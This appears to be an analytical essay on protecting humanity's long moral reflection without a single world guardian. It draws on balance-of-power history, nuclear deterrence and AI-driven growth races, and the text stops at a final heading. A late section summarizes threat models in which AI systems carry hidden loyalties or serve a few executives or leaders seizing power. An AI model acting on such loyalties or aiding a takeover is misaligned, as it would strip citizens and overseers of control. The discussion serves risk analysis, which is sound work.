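# Protecting long moral reflection without a world guardian: balance of power, defensive technology and binding agreements

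## What would a guardian protect, and what could take its place?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems or putting machines with fixed goals in charge. Two Oxford philosophers gave the idea its present form, William MacAskill in interviews from 2018 and Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risk of human extinction. One government, company or AI system that refused to wait could decide the future for everyone else. People often assume that only a guardian could prevent this, meaning a single power, human or AI, strong enough to stop anyone from ending the reflection early. The alternative is for several powers, none of them supreme, to keep one another from acting alone. Whether they could do so depends partly on how long the reflection would need to last.

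### How long the protection must last

MacAskill bases his case for a long reflection on the risk of moral error. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects later generations to find equally serious mistakes in today's morality. If so, it makes sense to keep options open until people know more. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea, in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years after humanity has cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing. He compares this period, relative to the billions of years that may follow, to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

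*What is existential security* sets out the three phases of Ord's version. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It then reflects, and finally acts on its conclusions. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes the passage where Ord names the Long Reflection and describes a humanity that is past the danger and able to take its time.

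The proposed length of the long reflection has fallen sharply. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that people in the field now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months. They reason that AI able to fit a hundred years of intellectual progress into ten would shorten reflection in the same proportion.

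Torges thinks this treats two activities as one. The first is learning, which means coming to more accurate beliefs. AI can speed that up enormously, and people could keep pace by deferring to systems that had repeatedly proved right. The second is becoming, which means a change in what a person values and how they decide. Suppose an AI simulates a wiser version of you and reports that, after enough thought, you would value a particular crystalline structure above everything. After hearing the report, you still don't care about the crystal. No procedure for simulating your wiser self is privileged either, so different simulations may return different answers and leave you no basis for choosing between them. On this view, only living through the process changes a person's values, and that takes something like a human lifetime. In a footnote to the essay, which was published by the research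 group Forethought, Torges adds that becoming arguably takes generations.

The argument is philosophical and relies on the view that some questions of value have no answer to discover. Torges replies that even if moral facts exist, a person who learns them may find them abhorrent and decline to act on them. People could also end the reflection quickly by handing their decisions to an AI, but they would first have to choose whether it should serve their present values, the values they would come to hold, or the moral facts whether they like them or not. The argument seems right and gives a reason why a worthwhile reflection would take decades, but it doesn't show that the people in charge will want one.

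Machines would speed up the learning that gives people the power to take irreversible steps, but people would still gain any wisdom about using that power at human speed. If a decade holds a century's progress, an arrangement protecting thirty years of reflection has to survive three centuries' worth of inventions, including weapons that nobody had thought of when it began.

The length also sets how reliable the arrangement must be. Suppose it has the same chance of failing every year, and that people want a 90 percent chance of its lasting the whole period:

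| Length of the reflection | Highest tolerable chance of failure per year |
|---|---|
| Six months | about 1 in 5 |
| 80 years, a long human life | about 1 in 760 |
| 10,000 years | about 1 in 95,000 |
| A million years | about 1 in 9.5 million |

The constant rate is a simplification, since an arrangement might grow safer with age. Still, a fragile truce could last through the period in the first row, while no human institution has lasted long enough to show that it could survive the period in the third.

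MacAskill has since suggested starting with a short pause instead of asking for the whole period at once. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* ("viatopia" is MacAskill's word for a society on track to a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be), the country that leads in AI pauses frontier development for one month. Its leaders may then see that they need another month, and then several more. This makes the reflection far more feasible to start. But the country that decides whether to start it is also the one best placed to end it, and could do so at each renewal.

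### Lock-in, and the guardian as a case of it

The protection has to prevent lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a ruler's power, becomes permanent or nearly so. In a political example from Forethought's essay, the leaders of a new world government make themselves secure for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return can come long before anyone has the means to rule forever, and nobody needs to have planned it.

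Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a technical way to keep a society's values fixed. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and partly because written instructions get lost or leave out some of what their writers meant. Artificial general intelligence, which Assadi defines as AI able to do almost all human labor more cheaply or better than people can, has neither problem. Such systems need not age, and error correction could preserve very detailed instructions indefinitely. If a system's goals drifted, it might be possible to restore an earlier copy. A society that let these systems make its main decisions and enforce its laws could keep its values fixed for as long as the machines ran. Assadi counts this as humanity choosing its future if "some group of humans", which could be very small, once decided on the goals.

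A guardian would have to watch for every such attempt anywhere, stop the ones it found, leave people free to reach conclusions it disliked, and step aside at the end. The economist Robin Hanson thinks even the first part is much harder than it sounds. In excerpts posted as *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he points out that many small, local choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be too hard to reverse. Preventing all irreversible change for centuries would mean supervising ordinary life, whereas preventing nuclear war means policing a few exceptional acts. Defenders of the long reflection can fairly answer that they want to rule out only the gravest steps, but somebody would then have to list those steps and keep the list current.

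The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". The term is broader than "guardian", since Bostrom allows that a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a body of global norms with effective means of enforcement could each be one. A guardian is a singleton with a particular job, and the fear is that it would stop doing that job while keeping its position. The government that secures ten years, then twenty, then forty might well have started as a guardian.

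Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a worldwide tyranny could outlast any national one. Its rulers would have no outside world to show them that a better way of life was possible. They would also have no competitors to fall behind, so they could let science and the economy stagnate, which would make their rule safer. They could follow the rule "Avoid all change". Hanson adds a milder worry, that a world government with no competition might decay, as old firms and legal systems do.

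There is still a serious case for a guardian. Assadi calls world government the most obvious way to stop competition from deciding everything, because an authority with a monopoly on force can, without any rival's consent, ban practices that give their adopters an advantage. Without such an authority, rivals must agree on what to ban and then trust or monitor one another for as long as the ban lasts. A guardian may also emerge whether or not anyone prefers one. Assadi considers both a gradual transfer of power by national elites and conquest by a country that pulls far ahead.

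The underlying difficulty remains even without a guardian. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls it the lock-in paradox, because people may first have to fix some institutions in place to keep a society's values open. A rule that protects free debate, for example, works only if the current majority cannot repeal it. The EA Forum entry reports a stronger version of the objection, which is that removing nearly all existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions that the reflection was supposed to consider. Ord's first phase therefore removes some of the freedom that the second needs.

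MacAskill later proposes making binding arrangements short-lived. A global convention could write a constitution that expires after a year, and then negotiate again. In the same essay, he warns that a minimal set of norms could lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. A treaty among rivals faces this risk as much as a world government does, but under a treaty somebody outside the enforcing body still has the strength to object.

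### What could do the work instead

Assadi's own concern is a different failure from tyranny. An "evolutionary future" is one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as Assadi thinks it did when farming displaced foraging. Three conditions could prevent it:

1. A world government bans practices that pay off in competition but that people do not want.
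2. Strong multilateral coordination lets a group of actors, such as states, prevent those practices together. The worldwide limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer are a modest precedent.
3. A strong defensive advantage lets a community ignore its competitors without being overrun. The foragers of the Andaman Islands had this for as long as farming peoples lacked the ships to reach them.

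If none of the three holds, Assadi sees no way for humanity to choose its future, and this gives a lower limit on the chance that it will fail to:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi proposes no figures, but simple ones show how much ruling out a guardian could raise the risk. If each of the three conditions has an even chance of being met, the chance of an unchosen future is at least 12.5 percent. Ruling out world government doubles that minimum to 25 percent, because the chance that the first condition fails rises from 50 to 100 percent. Raising the chance of strong coordination from 50 to 75 percent, for example, would bring the minimum back to 12.5 percent. The actual risk could be higher, because each condition makes a chosen future possible but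 not certain.

The decentralized proposals all rest on the second and third conditions. Deterrence prevents an attempt at lock-in by a credible threat that it will fail or bring punishment. This is a grudging form of coordination, since the parties need to agree only on what the others would do. Defensive technology makes it much easier to hold territory, computers or a way of life than to seize them, so that a lead in wealth or weapons does not turn into conquest. Agreements commit the parties not to take certain steps, and rely on inspectors or jointly built machinery, perhaps even a "night-watchman" AI confined to keeping the peace, to ensure that they comply. Plural reflection distributes the work among many communities, each protected from the others, so that one community's mistake does not spread to the rest.

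The line between a guardian and these alternatives is not always clear. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789). A worldwide league with real enforcement powers would raise the same doubt.

A long reflection also has to avoid lock-in, in which one party chooses the future for everyone. Stopping competition can prevent an evolutionary future that nobody chooses, but it can leave the risk of lock-in unchanged or make it worse. A strong defensive advantage would protect a ruler who had already fixed the values of a hundred million subjects as well as it protected the Andamanese. Each proposal should therefore be tested directly against lock-in by asking whether someone would see a lock-in move in time, be able to stop it, and have a reason to, since all three are necessary.

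The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, show the parts working together on a small scale. In the 1970s they had to avoid exhausting their waters. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes how they limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots, assigned the spots by lot, and moved along by one spot each day. The scheme worked without an outside enforcer because a fisher who found another boat in the day's spot knew about the breach at once, was there to contest it, and stood to lose the catch.

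Delay hardly matters in Alanya, because a cheat takes a day's fishing from somebody and the rotation resumes the next morning, but with lock-in it may matter more than anything else. In the first decade of MacAskill's world government, an outsider would see leaders who were hard to remove, which is common and seldom justifies a war. By the third term the danger would be plain and the reason to act overwhelming, but the government would have had thirty years to make sure nobody could stop it.

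## Has a balance of power kept rival value systems alive before?

Balance-of-power theory is the best-known reason to expect that no single power will take over. A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no actor can impose its will on all the others. According to the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, it requires no designer and no goodwill. States want to survive, so when one grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others arm themselves, copy its weapons and methods, and ally against it. Waltz believed that this held in every age.

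European history fits balance-of-power theory well. Napoleon beat several coalitions, but the other powers kept forming new ones until they won. However, scholars built the theory from European history, so that history cannot show that the theory holds elsewhere.

### How often balancing failed

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests the theory on eight systems of states outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), describes the cases at length: Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India, China before 221 BCE, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, East Asia from 1300 to 1900, and two studies of the rise of Rome.

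The researchers tested two predictions, that most systems would contain at least two powers of comparable strength and that when one state threatened to dominate, the others would mostly try to stop it. They tested outcomes and behavior separately because states might have tried to stop a dominant power and failed for reasons outside the theory. They counted a state as balancing only if it acted against the potential ruler of the whole system. Joining the strongest power to pursue a dispute with a neighbor counted as the opposite.

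The theory did badly in the eight cases, where Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Their book also includes a wider survey, which Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) summarizes. Across more than forty state systems and 7,500 years, balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, but most systems moved toward a single dominant power over time. The eight cases may therefore make balancing look weaker than it is, though an even chance is still poor for something that has to protect the whole future. By contrast, Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a policy paper from a Washington think tank, calls systems of three or more comparable powers by far the most common in history. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four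 books on the subject, concludes that balance is not the normal condition of international politics, but that a weak version of the theory might be saved.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why balancing fails. Stopping a conqueror benefits every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to others. Weak states may submit early to get better terms. When several powers are ambitious, nobody can be sure which one is the real danger, and weakening one may help another to dominate. States are slow to copy a rival's reforms because the reforms usually disadvantage powerful people at home. And a conqueror with good administrators can use taxes and soldiers from each new province to fight the next war.

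In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Hui compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BCE with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both had frequent wars, decaying feudal ties, sovereign territorial states and, for a long time, a balance of power. Hui argues that opposing alliances and the rising cost of expansion normally hold back a conqueror, but that a determined state can overcome both. It can bribe, deceive and divide its opponents so that they never fight together, and it can reform its army, taxes and administration so that conquest pays for itself. The state of Qin did all of this. It befriended distant states while it attacked nearby ones, and by 221 BCE it had conquered its last rival. European rulers more often hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold public offices, which raised resources quickly but left their states weaker.

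The centuries of division had also been good for Chinese thought. Confucians, Daoists, Mohists and Legalists competed for the attention of rulers, and a thinker whom one court ignored could try another. By the traditional account, eight years after unification the First Emperor ordered people to hand over their copies of the rival schools' books for burning. The dynasty fell a few years later and much of the thought survived, so this was not lock-in. But although China broke apart again several times, notably in the third century CE, someone eventually reunited it each time.

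Dominance did not always bring uniformity. Imperial China dominated Korea, Vietnam and Japan for centuries but, with some exceptions, accepted tribute and ceremony and let them govern themselves. Oxford University Press attributes the durability of this order to its legitimacy and to the restraint of Chinese rulers. Supporters of a guardian can fairly cite it as a case where a very strong power left its neighbors' ways of life alone, although the neighbors had no means of making it do so.

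Europe also had help from powers at the edge of its system, above all Russia and the United States, which came in when its own states could no longer contain the strongest among them. A worldwide contest that already included every major power would have no such outside help.

### A guardian for the atomic bomb

The Cold War is the most relevant case for the long reflection, because two blocs with incompatible ideas of a good society could each destroy the other. It might have gone differently, since in June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a guardian for them.

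Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech in which Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought only the best-informed body would recognize cheating. Violations would also be easier to detect, since anyone else seen running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules.

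Baruch worried most about breakout time, the time between a party's first breach of an agreement and the point when others can no longer stop it. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch therefore wanted punishment to be swift and certain, with no country able to veto it.

The plan included a balance of power as a fallback in case the guardian failed. Its forerunner, a State Department study called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed spreading the authority's plants among countries so that none would hold too many if the arrangement collapsed.

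Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace much of the trouble with the American plan to the order of its steps. The plan required the Soviet Union to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Five days after the United States presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying all bombs first, within three months, and keeping the veto. Each government asked the other to make itself vulnerable first. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later.

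Ten members of the commission voted for the plan on December 31, 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the abstentions were enough to defeat the plan, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Better drafting would probably not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe add that by the middle of 1946 the US and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

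They also point out that the quarrel over the veto probably mattered little, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. The authority could have watched every country, but it would have needed the armies of some to punish the others. A true guardian would need forces of its own, and in 1946 neither side would have agreed to create them.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this history to superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Nuclear policy did take that course, with a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency established in 1957. But one failure is weak evidence, and part of this history supports the case for a guardian, because a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history adopted an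 official policy of giving it up, though only on its own terms.

### How retaliation made conquest pointless

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, after several years in which some Americans had argued for attacking before it could. The combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Large numbers alone did not make either side safe, because what mattered was how many weapons would survive an attack. Secure second-strike forces, which can retaliate even after a surprise attack, changed the situation in four steps:

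1. As long as a country keeps its bombers on a few known airfields, an enemy might destroy them all by attacking first. In a crisis, both sides then have a reason to hurry.
2. The country moves part of its force out of reach. The first American submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and the Air Force put other missiles in hardened underground silos.
3. An attacker now has to expect retaliation even if the attack goes extremely well. If it destroys 95 percent of 2,000 warheads, the victim still has 100, enough to devastate the attacker's largest cities.
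4. When both sides have such forces, neither gains anything by going first, and each can afford to wait and check whether an alarm is real.

Strategists call the result mutual assured destruction. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, defined it as the ability of the United States, after absorbing a full attack, to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Armies could still cross borders, but nothing they could gain would justify such losses. This is deterrence by punishment, which, unlike a wall, doesn't require the defender to be able to stop the attack.

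Deterrence requires that retaliation get through, so missile defense became a serious threat to it. Suppose that a country has 1,000 warheads and its enemy builds 100 perfect interceptors. If the country launched all its warheads, the interceptors would stop one in ten. But if the enemy struck first and destroyed 900 warheads, the interceptors could stop all of the remaining 100. A shield of that size is therefore useful mainly to a side that attacks first. Its owner may want only safety, but the rival has to assume the worst and build more missiles. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe.

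The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972. Each could defend two sites, its capital and one missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. Both sides had thousands of warheads by then, so neither could hope to protect its cities with so few interceptors. Each monitored the other's compliance mainly by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

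It was an odd bargain, since both governments agreed to leave their own people exposed. But it required very little trust, much less than Baruch's plan. Both sides kept their weapons, so a side that cheated could gain little before the other noticed and responded.

### Deterrence or luck

The arrangement came close to failing at least twice. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped talk him out of it. Other accounts are less dramatic. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that nobody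 would start a war with five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the exercise was.

Waltz and the political scientist Scott Sagan drew opposite conclusions from this record in their book-length debate, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz thought deterrence was robust because leaders don't have to be wise or calculate finely for it to work. He argued that anyone can see how destructive a nuclear war would be, and that even a modest chance of retaliation is enough to stop leaders from attacking. In 1962 both leaders looked for a way out. Waltz even expected a gradual spread of nuclear weapons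 to more countries to make the world more peaceful.

Sagan replied that military organizations, rather than governments, directly control weapons, and that these organizations have routines, blind spots and interests of their own. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a night during the Cuban crisis when a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The alarm set off the wrong signal at a base in Wisconsin, where pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them before they took off.

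Waltz and Sagan partly answer different questions. Waltz explains why no leader chose nuclear war, and Sagan explains how one could have started without anyone choosing it. Both may well be right, but a long reflection would need protection from both kinds of war.

The absence of nuclear war does little to settle the dispute, because peace was quite likely even at a risk too high for a long reflection. If the chance of nuclear war was 1 percent a year, the 42 years from the first Soviet test to the end of the Soviet Union would still have passed without one about 66 percent of the time. At 1 in 760 a year, the level that would give an 80-year reflection a 90 percent chance of survival, they would have done so about 95 percent of the time. Over 80 years, however, a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to a 55 percent chance of war. The near misses are better evidence than the peace, and they make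 it hard to believe that the risk was anywhere near as low as 1 in 760.

### Whose values survived

While the balance lasted, neither bloc could impose its system on the other, and people in each could see that another way of running a society existed, which is what supporters of decentralized reflection want. The Soviet bloc then changed from within, without a foreign army forcing it to. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections after 1985, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks as communist governments in Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The deterrent may even have made reform easier, since experimenting is less risky for a government that nobody can invade.

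But the weapons gave the Soviet leaders only a chance to reconsider. They had protected Stalin's system just as well, and would have protected it for another century if his successors had wanted to keep it.

The balance of power gave smaller countries much less protection. In autumn 1956 Hungarians rose against their Soviet-backed government, and a reforming prime minister, Imre Nagy, promised multiparty government and withdrawal from the Soviet alliance. On November 4 Soviet tanks moved into Budapest. About 2,500 Hungarians died, some 200,000 fled, and the new government later hanged Nagy. In 1968 Alexander Dubček's government in Czechoslovakia ended censorship and tried to build what it called socialism with a human face. The Soviet Union and its allies invaded that August.

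American leaders knew what was happening, and they had spoken of liberating Eastern Europe. But sending troops would have risked nuclear war over countries that the United States had never promised to defend, and Soviet leaders knew it. A threat of mutual destruction is believable only if a government might accept destruction to defend what is at stake. The American deterrent covered West Berlin, partly because a Soviet attack there would have killed American soldiers in the first hours, but it didn't cover Budapest or Prague. The United States also used force against choices it disliked within its own sphere, as when it helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954.

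The Czechoslovak case is especially relevant because Dubček was trying something that neither bloc offered. The balance of power preserved the value systems backed by nuclear weapons but did not protect a third that people were still working out. A long reflection is meant to give people time to work out such systems.

### What AI rivals would have in common with the superpowers

At least four features helped the Cold War balance hold. The right-hand column draws partly on Zaidi and Dafoe, who compare nuclear weapons with AI on several of these features.

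| Feature | Nuclear rivalry | AI rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Two governments owned nearly all the weapons | Partly shared: a few companies lead, but it is easier for others to enter |
| Visible weapons | Satellites could count silos and bombers, and instruments could detect tests | Mostly missing: large data centers are visible, but the abilities of the software in them are not |
| Slow change | Four years from the first American bomb to the first Soviet one, and more than a decade to secure forces | Doubtful: new generations of AI systems can arrive within months |
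| Assured retaliation | A victim could destroy the attacker even after losing most of its forces | No proven equivalent |

The number of actors may matter less for war than people assume. Stimson Center finds that wars are more frequent when there are three or more great powers, but that these are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between the great powers. The number of actors matters more for bargaining. Two governments could negotiate the 1972 treaty because together they controlled almost everything it covered. Private companies do most of the work on AI, so governments would first have to bind their own firms.

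The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, but slow change made it less dangerous than it sounds. For much of that time, the United States had too few bombs to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. An equally long lead in a technology that advances faster could give a much larger advantage.

The lack of assured retaliation is the most serious difference. Some strategists propose that rivals deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead, but nobody has shown that this threat would still work after a project had succeeded. Nuclear arsenals still exist and would make it very risky for an AI leader to conquer a nuclear power by force. They might not deter a leader who could find the submarines, intercept the missiles or win without invading.

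Nuclear rivals could also reach a point where they had enough weapons. Once a country was sure that a few hundred warheads would survive any attack, another thousand added almost nothing to its safety, and it could let a rival build more without endangering itself. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which more AI capability would stop adding strategic value. Without one, the side that is behind cannot safely stop trying to catch up.

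## Will power stay balanced while AI progress speeds up?

Under ordinary economic growth, a balance of power can last a long time without anyone working to preserve it. In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage every year. If the US economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. A group of countries strong enough to hold back the leader today would still be strong enough then.

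AI could change this by making large economies grow at a faster percentage rate than small ones. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, explains how. Today an economy cannot quickly turn its output into more workers. Once AI and robots can do nearly all human work, it can use its output to build more of them, which then produce enough to build still more. Davidson asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage this way, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all the others if it chooses. Growing this way would not require it to attack anyone or break any international norm. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

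### How a constant delay becomes a widening gap

Suppose that each actor's yearly growth rate is 10 percent times its own size. An actor of size 1.0 starts growing at 10 percent a year and an actor of size 1.2 at 12 percent, and both rates rise as the actors grow. With continuous growth, an actor that starts at size s reaches s / (1 − 0.1 × s × t) after t years.

| Year | Smaller actor | Larger actor | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at a fixed 10 percent |
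|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The formula gives the larger actor an infinite size four months after the last row, so real growth would have to slow before then. But a sixfold lead might be enough for that actor to dominate.

The smaller actor needs 20 months to reach the larger one's starting size, and it stays exactly 20 months behind throughout. But the gap in size grows from a fifth of the smaller actor's size at first to five times its size by the eighth year.

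In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI companies. For the last couple of years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same lead of a few months could give one company vastly more powerful systems than anyone else has. A steady gap in months is therefore poor evidence that power is staying balanced.

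### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Countries that trade with one another behave more like a single large economy than like the isolated countries in the simple model, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest.

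The United States might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The threshold gives the others a chance to hold back a leader just by trading among themselves. They may also have allies inside the leading bloc. Suppose that 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and if the leader is a single country, its government can stop any part of it from breaking away.

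Dependence on trade might not restrain a leading country for long, even though no country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chip factories, for example, need machines built by the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to build them itself. But if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what was left. If its economy could later double within a year or even a week, it would soon make up the loss.

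The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Other countries can copy what a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, one published graph made such systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign buyers can take apart a robot or a phone. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, a German factory build the new machines in Germany.

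Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The American government would have to forbid its companies to make some of their most profitable sales. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong thinks secrets would become much easier to keep, because once AI systems do the research, no human needs to know the important details and a foreign government has nobody to recruit as a spy. That seems right about research secrets, but it doesn't help a company that wants to sell robots abroad.

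The analysis sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. They would have a strong reason to consider it, and they might have to decide while its lead still looked small.

### The leads in late 2026

Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, puts US labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with about seven times as much compute, or computing capacity. Chan, in testimony to a US House committee, described a lag of "several months or more". Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, also describes them as not far behind and attributes the remaining gap to their shortage of compute. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so they trail the leading closed models by at least as much as Chinese labs trail American ones.

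Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the compute matters much more than the months. China could wipe out a lead of a few months overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it, or could shorten it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Nobody can copy a data center that way. Parrack estimates the American advantage in compute at nine to one and converts it into two others:

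- A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- With equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its compute into research and each US lab matched that amount out of its own supply, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else.

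Parrack uses these numbers to show that the United States could slow its research for safety and still keep its lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. Both arguments are encouraging for anyone who wants a pause, but they also suggest that a pause would depend heavily on American restraint. The United States could speed up again whenever it liked, and China, with a ninth of the compute, would have little means of making it keep its commitments.

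### Taking power from inside

The comparison between countries treats each country as a single actor. If a few people took over the leading country, a balance between countries would no longer protect that country's citizens, and it might soon stop protecting anyone else.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) gives a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. It comes from personal guesses, some of them combined in a simple model, so it is best read as a careful opinion. Still, a risk of that size is far too high for the reflection to have a 90 percent chance of lasting.

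Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, because a company acting alone has to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to act. An alliance between the elected leader and the company removes that check.

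Seizing a country has always required many people's help. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow detained Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove the need for such help. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the government and army then adopt. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan and carry out a takeover.

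In Qureshi's interview, Hadshar also warns that a small elite could gradually gain control of political and economic decisions without anyone staging a coup.

A coup in the leading country would also remove the main obstacle to that country outgrowing everyone else. Davidson expects technology to keep flowing abroad because American companies compete with each other and Americans value freedom and prosperity. A small group using obedient AI to run the government could stop the sales. Other countries therefore have a stake in the leading country's courts, legislature and chain of command, even though they have almost no say over them.

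A single company might even outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories. If these doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson first expected doubling to take about a year, which would make this very unlikely, but later found faster doubling more plausible. During all that time, the company would still have to keep its government from intervening.

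### Making technology spread

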